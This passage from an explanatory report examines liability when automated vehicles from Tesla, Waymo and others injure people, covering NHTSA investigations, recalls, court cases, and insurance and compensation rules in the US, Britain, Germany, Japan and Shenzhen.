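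### "Mad Max" and the traffic-violation investigation

In October 2025, Tesla introduced an FSD speed profile called Mad Max, a name it had first used in 2018. Tesla said the profile offered "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Drivers soon reported cars speeding and rolling through stop signs. Shepardson reported that Tesla didn't immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment but reposted a message recommending the mode to people who were "running late".

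Tesla chose to offer faster driving, but these reports don't establish that it programmed the mode to exceed speed limits or how much extra danger it expected. If, for example, the mode drove at 80 mph on a highway where a calmer profile would drive at 70, it would save 64 seconds over 10 miles, but the car would carry about 31% more energy into a crash at full speed.

NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the mode and said that the person behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. That responsibility doesn't rule out a defect, though it may affect how a court divides fault. Tesla's early 2023 recall of FSD Beta had already covered speeding. NHTSA said the software might not respond adequately to changes in the speed limit, or might not adequately account for drivers who set a speed above the limit.

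Earlier in October 2025, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation covering about 2.88 million Teslas, described in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were injured. Most of the reports involved cars entering junctions on a red light or moving into oncoming lanes. Some cars had reportedly stopped at a red light and then driven on. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault might be repeatable.

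The agency wanted to know whether FSD was acting so unexpectedly that drivers had no chance to intervene. These incidents look more like malfunctions than a trade of safety for speed, since a manufacturer seems to have little reason to program a car to drive into oncoming traffic.

By December, NHTSA had 80 reports. Its information request to Tesla listed red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings, but didn't mention speeding or Mad Max. However, its definition of the alleged defect could include a car's response to speed-limit signs, and NHTSA had said it might consider other violations. Mad Max could therefore become part of this investigation, but the 58 original reports aren't evidence against it, because NHTSA opened the investigation before it asked about the mode.

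Tesla was slow to provide the records. In January 2026 it said it had 8,313 left to review and could get through about 300 a day, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). At that rate, the review would take about 28 days. The investigation was still open in March, when the agency gave Tesla until 17 April to finish answering a question about individual crashes (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

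### The petition about school zones

On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. Its summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. The agency counted four incidents and no crashes. Three of the incidents came from social media reports included in the petition.

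NHTSA has 120 days from receiving a petition to grant or deny it, so a decision is due around 21 January 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Granting the petition would start a formal investigation, but it would not mean that the agency had found a defect.

Even if the videos show speeding, they can't show that Tesla chose it. The software might have misread a sign, used an old map or failed to recognise that the school zone was active. Investigators would need to compare the speed limit the car had registered with the target speed its planner had set. If the car had registered a 20 mph limit and the planner still set 25, Tesla would have to explain why. When a robotaxi runs unsupervised, Tesla also can't argue that a driver should have slowed it down.

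### Waymo's assertive driving

Waymo has defended making its cars "confidently assertive", saying San Francisco's busy traffic requires it. Bindley spoke to a regular passenger who had avoided Waymo's cars downtown because they weren't agile enough. One had left her stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks they drive at least as well as an Uber driver.

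A pedestrian complained to Bindley that a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped another Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. Chris Ludwick, the Waymo product manager, wouldn't discuss particular incidents but said the company designs its cars to respect road rules.

Waymo has acknowledged that it made its cars generally more assertive and decided to let them cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped truck. There is no similar evidence that it intended the illegal U-turn, which could have been a mapping or detection error. A Waymo car seen rolling through a stop sign may also have been malfunctioning, because Waymo says it designs its cars to stop completely.

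An assertive driving style isn't a safety defect in itself, so NHTSA would have to identify a manoeuvre that added unreasonable risk. For example, accelerating the moment a pedestrian has passed saves perhaps a second but leaves little margin if the person drops something and turns back. Crossing a double yellow line on an empty street, by contrast, might add almost no danger and prevent a long queue. The federal investigations into Waymo's school-bus incidents and the Santa Monica crash concern specific behaviour rather than the cars' general driving style.

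### The school-bus recall

To keep traffic moving, Waymo designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, so they drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out.

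This account comes from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo included the feature deliberately, but driving past the buses was a malfunction. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and the new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Waymo knew of 12 related police citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, which works out to one citation per 1.2 million miles. A company could easily miss such a rare fault in road tests, so it would need to simulate encounters with school buses whenever it changed the prediction software.

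Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. The company also said it had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but neither comparison removed the need for a recall.

Waymo was under pressure when it filed the recall, which it called voluntary. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents and wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations office, asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it planned to file a recall.

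The updated cars still passed school buses. In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for one and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The wrong answer was a human error in a system Waymo had designed, rather than a programmed decision to save time. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concluded that the recall had not fully fixed the problem, and NHTSA is examining the problem again in its recall query of November 2026.

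Two later recalls also involved how Waymo's cars responded to competing dangers. In April 2026, an empty car on a 40 mph road detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, but slowed instead of stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). In May, seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)). The filings don't show that anyone chose either response to save time, but they show that companies recall cars over badly ordered priorities as well as broken parts.

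### Using a recall as evidence

A recall isn't enough to win a damages case. The victim must still prove that the car involved had the defect and that the defect caused the injury. If a Waymo car hit a cyclist while turning left, the school-bus recall would do little to help the cyclist's case.

Even when a company appears to admit a defect, the admission may carry limited weight. In *Important Safety Recall*, its letter to owners about rolling stops, Tesla said it had "decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". Federal rules prescribe almost exactly that wording, so Tesla's lawyers could say that the company was complying with the rules, not admitting fault in a particular crash.

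The federal restriction on using later repairs as evidence doesn't apply to recalls made before a crash. Judges disagree about whether it excludes recalls made after a crash under pressure from a regulator. A child hit by a car still running recalled software would therefore have a much stronger case than one hit a month before the company discovered the fault.

The chronology may be the most useful part of a recall report. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus fault in October 2025. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a fix, which reached the last cars on 17 November. If a car had hit a child beside a school bus on 10 November, the family could have asked why Waymo hadn't kept cars without the fix off school routes. The dates alone wouldn't prove recklessness, because rushing out untested software is also dangerous, but they would make it hard for Waymo to claim it hadn't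 known about the fault.

A closed investigation is weaker evidence for the company than it may appear. NHTSA may stop because it has too few reports or more urgent work, and it commonly states that closing a file is not a finding that no defect exists. It may also close one stage of an investigation to move to a more serious one. CarPro's *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation of FSD crashes in poor visibility and moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million Teslas.

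### Regulatory compliance as a defence

The taxi company might argue that its cars meet every federal safety standard. But the 1966 Act explicitly provides that compliance doesn't exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims. Under the Third Restatement, a jury deciding whether a design is defective may consider compliance but still find against the manufacturer.

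Some states give the defence more weight. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard governing the risk that caused the injury. The victim can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld relevant information from the regulator. Federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but none specifies how fast an automated car should pass parked vehicles. Meeting them therefore would not trigger the presumption for the taxi's 30 mph setting.

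American carmakers also certify their own vehicles. Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab met all applicable standards, and in September 2026 the agency began auditing how the company reached that conclusion. One question in NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) is how far Tesla relied on its own decision that some standards didn't apply to a car without ordinary controls. A jury should therefore not mistake certification for a government finding that the car drives safely.

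Germany and Britain require official authorisation for driverless cars. That authorisation could be better evidence for the company, especially if officials examined the speed setting and the expected collisions. Under both the EU directive and Britain's Consumer Protection Act, a manufacturer also has a defence if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. The taxi company couldn't use this defence, because a 30 mph limit allows that speed but doesn't require it.

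### When federal law overrides a state claim

Damages claims in the United States usually arise under state law, but valid federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. A company can use this rule, called pre-emption, as a defence. If it succeeds, the claim fails however dangerous the company's design was.

The leading case about cars is *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag. Federal rules at the time were phasing in airbags and other automatic restraints, and deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of protection. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law pre-empted her claim, because a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated that policy.

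In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a claim over a minivan that had only a lap belt in one of its rear seats. Federal rules let Mazda install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there, but the Court found that preserving this choice was not an important federal objective. A regulation therefore does not block a claim merely by permitting a design.

A company has even less protection when a regulator has not acted. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), two truck manufacturers argued that federal law barred claims over their failure to fit antilock brakes. No federal standard on the subject was in force, and the Court let the claims proceed. By the same reasoning, the family of a child hit by the taxi could sue over its speed setting even if NHTSA had closed an investigation without seeking a recall.

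A future federal standard could change this. Suppose NHTSA let automated taxis choose any speed up to 30 mph past parked cars, and said it wanted to preserve that choice to keep traffic moving. The company could then argue, as Honda did, that a state jury must not punish it for making that choice. If the standard only set 30 mph as a maximum, the family would have a good argument that states could still expect more care outside a school.

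## Who pays: drivers, owners, insurers and companies

If no federal rule blocks the claim, the child's family still has to decide whom to sue and find out whether that person or company can pay. They first need to establish whether anyone was supposed to be watching the road.

### The driver who picks the faster mode

Suppose a privately owned car with driver assistance, rather than a driverless taxi, hits the child. The driver had selected a "quick" profile, which passes parked cars at 30 mph, while the standard profile slows to 25. The car reacts and brakes as the taxi did, so it hits the child at 18 mph.

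The family's lawyer would usually sue the driver first. A person using driver assistance is still legally in charge of the car's speed, and most drivers have at least some insurance. Proving that someone drove too fast past a school also takes far less expert evidence than proving that software has a defective design. Prosecutors tend to start with the driver too. In *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (Jurist, 2023), Widen and Koopman point out that prosecutors charged the human supervisor after the Uber crash in Tempe and after a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash in California. They think those decisions ignored automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works.

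The driver's attention may matter less here than it seems. Once the child appears, a person who needs a second to react can't brake sooner than software that needs half a second. An attentive driver could have prevented the injury only by slowing down earlier or leaving the quick profile off, so the family should focus on the driver's failure to do either.

Most American states use comparative fault, under which the jury divides responsibility for an injury into percentages. If the victim was also careless, the victim's percentage is deducted from the award. Maryland, Virginia and a few other places keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim generally gets nothing.

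States also differ on what happens when one defendant can't pay. Suppose the child's losses are $1.2 million, and the jury finds the driver 60% responsible and the manufacturer 40%. The driver has no savings and $30,000 of insurance, the legal minimum in Texas for one injured person.

| Rule | Manufacturer pays | Driver's insurer pays | Child receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its own share | $480,000 | $30,000 | $510,000 |
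| Each defendant owes the whole sum | $1,170,000 | $30,000 | $1,200,000 |

Under the second rule, the manufacturer can try to recover the driver's share from the driver, but it would probably never collect it. Texas generally applies the first rule to a defendant whose share of the fault is 50% or less and the second to one whose share is higher. If the jury raised the manufacturer's share from 50% to 51%, this child would receive $570,000 more.

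### When the manufacturer shares the blame

The manufacturer's best defence is that the driver chose the quick profile and could have slowed down at any time. That defence is strong if the company explained what the profile does, kept it within the law and made sure drivers using it watched the road.

The case for blaming the driver is weaker if the driver didn't have the information needed to choose well. The speedometer shows 30 mph, but not that the planning software has estimated the chance of a hidden child and accepted that risk. A company that describes a profile as "quick" without mentioning the smaller safety margin has withheld the most important fact. A company that promotes such a mode to impatient people, as Tesla did with Mad Max, also can't claim to be surprised when they choose it.

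Telling drivers to pay attention may not be enough. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, it is unreasonable to rely on human supervisors without a solid basis for ensuring that they stay attentive and can react in time. A normal drive can turn fatal within seconds, but someone who has stopped following the traffic may need tens of seconds to understand what is happening. If the company's own data show that users of the quick profile look away more often, the company should expect some of them to miss a hazard.

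The driver chooses among driving profiles that the company designed. A jury could reasonably blame the driver more for using the quick profile outside a school, where the danger was obvious, and the company more if the profile drove faster than its description suggested. In *Benavides*, the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

A lawsuit filed in June 2026 shows how much may depend on the car's data. On the evening of 19 June, Michael Butler was in the driving seat of a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street in Katy, near Houston. The street ended at a junction where he had to turn right, but the car went straight and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room.

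As ABC News (2026) reported in *Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued Butler and Tesla for negligence. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for more than $1 million plus punitive damages. Butler had told the sheriff's office that an automated system was on. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied on social media that Butler had overridden the system by pushing the accelerator all the way down, and that the car had reached 73 mph. The family's lawyer, Ryan Zehl, said he hadn't seen that data and would request it.

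Investigators have since found some truth in both accounts. The NTSB states in its preliminary findings, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), that Butler had engaged Full Self-Driving and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its final report could take 12 to 24 months, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. Officers arrested Butler for manslaughter on 1 July, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July (ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026)).

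On these facts, the car's speed doesn't seem to result from a decision by Tesla's engineers to accept more risk. A person pressed the pedal, though nobody has established why. The family can still argue that the car should have warned him, limited its power or turned before the end of the street. To judge those arguments, a jury would need to know what the car detected, what it displayed and whether it was still steering.

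If the jury set damages at $5 million and found Tesla 10% responsible, the company would owe $500,000 in compensation. The family would have to collect the other $4.5 million from Butler and his insurer. Tesla would owe the full $5 million only if its share of responsibility exceeded 50%, which seems unlikely if the preliminary findings hold.

### Ten seconds to take over

Koopman wants to stop companies from using human drivers as a "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term for someone who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having little control over it. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a congressional committee that one carmaker was telling customers they could play video games while its car drove. The company would not commit to being responsible if the car then crashed.

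Those customers face legal risk because a manufacturer's description of a feature doesn't bind a court. Widen and Koopman warn in Jurist that a judge could hold the user of a Level 3 car criminally liable for how it drove, even if the manual allowed the user to read a book.

In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose a statute that fixes who is responsible at each moment. It distinguishes four modes of operation (testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional) and sets rules for moving responsibility from the machine to the human. Koopman summarised the main rule in AutoVision News' *The Moral Crumple Zone*. While the computer is steering, it has the duty of care, and the manufacturer is responsible for any breach. The duty can return to the human if the car signals them to take over or if they ignore warnings from the system that monitors their attention.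 In either case, the human has 10 seconds to regain control before becoming responsible.

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) describes a rule under which the human could not be at comparative fault, as a matter of law, during the 10 seconds after the car asks them to take over. At 60 mph, a car covers about 270 metres in that time. If the car asked for help four seconds before a crash, the manufacturer would remain responsible. Without such a rule, a company could reduce its liability by designing the software to hand over control whenever a crash looked likely.

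The 10-second figure matches the grace period in a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. No fixed number will suit every handover. A driver who has been watching a film may need longer than 10 seconds to understand a complicated junction, and the car may already have driven into a position where nobody could avoid a crash. But someone who looks up after two seconds, sees a child ahead and does nothing seems to deserve some blame. Koopman also describes a duty to intervene when a person can reasonably be expected to know that they should, so a legislature would have to specify how that duty fits with the grace period.

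In the quick-profile example, this approach would hold the manufacturer responsible for the car's speed, because the computer was steering and the driver had no warning. The family could claim against the company first and leave it to argue that the driver shouldn't have chosen that profile. The approach fits the Katy crash less well. Even if the software was steering, Butler controlled the speed, so a rule based on steering alone would wrongly hold the manufacturer responsible for it.

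German law is more flexible about Level 3. Drivers may look away from the road but must take over without undue delay if the car signals them to, or if it is obvious that the system can no longer drive properly. The time they get can vary with the handover, but they can't know beforehand how many seconds a court will accept.

### A driverless taxi in three countries

In the original parked-cars example, nobody is supervising. Suppose the child suffers a brain injury and needs lifelong care, and the losses come to 12 million in local currency. The table shows who would pay in each country. The British row assumes that the government has authorised the taxi for self-driving, so the special insurance rules apply.

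| Country | Who pays the child first | Does the choice of 30 mph matter at this stage? | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The taxi's insurer | Only if the child was partly to blame | A company that the insurer can prove was liable |
| Germany | The taxi operator's insurer, up to €10 million | Only for losses above that limit | A manufacturer or supplier responsible for the fault |
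| United States | The company or its insurer, after a settlement or judgment | Yes, it is central to the claim | Usually the same company |

### Britain: the insurer pays first

The UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Claimants don't have to prove negligence or a defect. If a public body is exempt from insuring its vehicle, the owner pays instead.

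The family does have to show that the taxi at least partly caused the accident. The Act doesn't define "caused". A taxi that drives into a child at 18 mph should easily count as a cause, but it is less clear that a stationary taxi would if a child cycled into the back of it.

The insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly to blame. British courts rarely blame very young children, but older ones can lose much of their compensation. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus on a Scottish country road, and a car doing about 50 mph hit her. The driver hadn't slowed down for the bus. The first judge found the girl 90% responsible. An appeal court reduced this to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court reduced it to 50%.

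A 13-year-old with the same share of blame in the taxi case would receive £6 million instead of £12 million. The court would decide the shares by treating the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault, so the taxi's speed is relevant even at this stage, though what the engineers knew about the danger probably isn't.

After paying, the insurer can claim the money from anyone else who was legally liable to the child. Evidence of the risk trade becomes important in that claim. Suppose one company runs the taxis and another supplies the driving software. The operator's insurer pays the family £12 million, then sues the software company. The insurer must prove, as the family would have had to, that the software company was negligent or that the product was defective. Its best evidence would be the version history showing a doubled delay penalty and the simulation report comparing the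 two speeds.

The UK Parliament gave insurers two years to bring such a claim, starting when a judgment, arbitration award or enforceable agreement fixes the amount they owe the victim. An insurer can't profit from the claim. If it settled with the family for £8 million and then recovered £12 million from the software company, it would have to give the family the extra £4 million.

If one company wrote the software and ran the taxis, the insurer will often have nobody else to sue, because insurers normally can't recover from their own customers for a risk they agreed to cover. The company would still pay through its premiums. On the earlier figures, driving at 30 mph everywhere causes harm worth about 47 cents a mile. Slowing down on the riskiest streets reduces this to about 25 cents, and the delay costs less than one cent a mile. An insurer that knew about the speed setting could offer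 a much lower premium to a company that slowed its taxis on those streets.

An insurer that saw only past claims might miss the difference for years, especially with a small fleet that had been lucky. It should therefore ask for the simulation results before setting a price.

Insurance can also change what courts expect of drivers. Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, notes that after legislatures made motor insurance compulsory, courts across the common law world raised the standard of care while still officially requiring only reasonable driving. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), for example, the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, experienced one. Judges may similarly expect more of a taxi company if they know an insurer will pay.

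Under the 2018 Act, an insurer can refuse to compensate a policyholder for injuries that resulted directly from a software change the policy prohibited, or from not installing an update that the policyholder knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured pedestrian, but it can then recover the money from the policyholder to the extent that the policy allows. If a private owner hacked a car to make it drive faster past parked cars and it hit a child, the insurer would have to compensate the child, and the owner could have to repay the insurer.

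### The company's duties under the 2024 Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with who is responsible for keeping the cars safe. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Driverless services will also need a licensed operator. If a car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or suspend the authorisation.

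The person in the driving seat of an authorised car, known as the user-in-charge, will generally be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. That person can still commit an offence, for example by failing to take over within the time allowed after a proper request.

Officials are still working out the details of the Act's careful-and-competent standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes that self-driving cars should have to match careful and competent drivers but need not outperform them, and describes this as a higher standard than the average driver. When the previous government consulted on that standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some people wanted a higher standard, but the department replied that nobody had defined what that would mean and that it could delay cars that would make the roads safer.

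The draft principles are based on how a car drives, including whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to road conditions. A taxi that passed a school at 30 mph as children were leaving could therefore fail to meet them even if it hit no one. The department thinks the principles could also help it decide whether to punish a company after a crash. They don't cover the moment when a car hands control back to a person, which other rules will address.

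These protections have had little practical effect so far. The insurer's duty to pay under the UK's 2018 Act has been in force since April 2021, but it applies only to vehicles that the government has recognised as self-driving. As of 19 June 2026, the government hadn't listed any, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026). It collected evidence for the detailed regulations until March 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records, and its consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September. Ministers have said they aim to implement the 2024 Act fully in the second half of 2027. If a trial vehicle without government recognition hit a child before then, the family would have to rely on an ordinary negligence or product liability claim.

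A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving uses almost the same standard, a "competent and careful human driver". The department expected it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The regulation would harmonise how those countries approve vehicles but wouldn't cover who compensates a victim.

### Germany: the keeper pays, up to a limit

In Germany, the family would claim from the taxi's keeper (*Halter*), the person or company that controls how the vehicle is used and pays to run it. The keeper is strictly liable for injuries caused by operating the vehicle. The only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. A child running into the road doesn't count. The family can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

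German law is more generous than British law to a child who ran out without looking. Children under 10 don't share the blame for an accidental collision with a motor vehicle, so a nine-year-old would receive full compensation. The speed and what the engineers knew don't affect this claim.

But under strict liability, the keeper of most cars owes at most €5 million for all the deaths and injuries in one accident. Germany doubled this limit to €10 million for crashes caused by automated driving. The child with losses of €12 million would still be €2 million short. If the taxi hit two children with losses that large, they would have to share the €10 million.

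The family can claim the rest by proving that someone was at fault, because the ceiling doesn't apply to fault-based claims. It may also have a product liability claim under Germany's new law implementing the EU directive. In either claim, the 30 mph setting matters to the family as well as to the companies dividing the cost. If the keeper bought its software from a supplier, the keeper's insurer can also use evidence about the setting to recover what it paid.

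The family's best argument might come from a German traffic rule that requires drivers to avoid endangering children, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. A driverless vehicle must be able to obey this rule too. Courts expect drivers to take extra care where children are visible or likely to appear, but not on every street where a child might conceivably be hiding. A planner might break the rule even at the speed limit if it drove a car past a school at that speed as pupils were leaving.

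The technical supervisor approves manoeuvres when a driverless vehicle gets stuck and can switch it off remotely, but doesn't have to watch the road continuously. In the parked-cars example, the planner set the speed at 30 mph without human approval, so the supervisor did nothing wrong. The supervisor could be liable if the taxi had stopped and they had carelessly approved a manoeuvre that injured someone. The keeper's insurance must cover the supervisor too, so the victim wouldn't have to rely on the supervisor's own money for compensation.

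### Where Japan and Shenzhen differ

Japan also makes the vehicle's operator pay for injuries unless it proves all of the following: that it and any driver took proper care, that the victim or someone else was at fault, and that the vehicle had no defect. The taxi company would therefore have to defend its 30 mph setting at the first stage, while a German keeper would have to do so only if the losses exceeded the ceiling.

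The Chinese city of Shenzhen adopted rules in 2022 that put more of the initial burden on drivers and owners. If an automated car with a driver on board is at fault in a crash, the driver must compensate the victim, even if the system was driving. If nobody is in the driving seat, the owner or manager of the vehicle pays. Either can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The victim has someone to claim from immediately, but a private driver may have to fight a large company to get the money back.

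### The United States: a different answer in each state

Under American law, the child generally has no right to be paid until someone has established fault or a defect. One small exception is in New York, where the insurer of a car that hits a pedestrian pays up to $50,000 of medical bills and other basic losses regardless of fault. To recover the rest of the $12 million, the family must settle with the company or win a negligence or product liability claim, so the reason for choosing 30 mph is central to the case from the start.

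Ng (2024), in *Back in the Driver's Seat*, complains that the federal government had offered only voluntary guidance while states adopted different rules. UC Davis' *Reshaping Liability and Insurance Rules for Automated Vehicles* warns that such differences can make it harder to compensate victims efficiently. The table shows how laws passed in four states between 2017 and 2019 identify the driver or operator when an automated system is doing all the driving.

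| State | Driver or operator |
|---|---|
| Florida | The automated driving system |
| Texas | The owner of the automated driving system, for traffic laws |
| Georgia | Whoever causes the vehicle to travel with the system engaged |
| Tennessee | The system, for traffic laws and for deciding whether the vehicle's owner is liable |

Calling the software the driver doesn't by itself help the child, because software has no money or insurance. These laws mainly determine who must obey traffic rules, and the taxi in the example was within the speed limit. Tennessee's law could help an owner who used a self-driving car properly, since the owner could argue that the system was driving. The family would then have to seek compensation from the manufacturer. Widen and Koopman's "computer driver" would make the manufacturer pay whenever the software drove negligently.

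A robotaxi company usually owns its cars and often writes the software too, so the family has an obvious defendant. If another firm supplied the software, the taxi company can try to recover some of the cost through its contract or a separate claim. The defendant may not be able to pay in full, though. California requires companies to show that they can cover $5 million in damages before they test or deploy automated cars on public roads. A company owned by Alphabet could easily pay the other $7 million, but a start-up might go bankrupt.

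If the app's terms require disputes to go to private arbitration, an injured passenger may find it harder to get compensation than the child on the pavement, who never accepted those terms and can go to court. Koopman told Congress that arbitration reduces what each injury costs the manufacturer and can keep defects out of public view.

California police can now send manufacturers notices of noncompliance, which fill a gap in traffic enforcement. Officers in San Bruno couldn't ticket a Waymo car that made an illegal U-turn, because it had no driver. A company that receives a notice must pass it on to the state's motor vehicle department, which can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notice isn't a fine, and it doesn't prove that the company owes anyone damages. But a company that had received several notices for speeding near the same school could no longer claim to be unaware of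 the problem.

Congress could set a national rule. In 2023, the House committee that heard Koopman's testimony was considering rival bills from Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat. Koopman asked the committee to write the manufacturer's duty of care into federal law, then let the states apply their own liability rules.

Latta introduced a new version, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, early in the year. As introduced, it would require companies to prepare a safety case (an organised argument, backed by evidence, that their system is safe) and would limit the states' power to regulate how automated cars perform. A federal law would matter to the injured child mainly if it blocked damages claims under state law. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017 that would have preserved those claims, but the Senate never voted on it. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by the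 end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.
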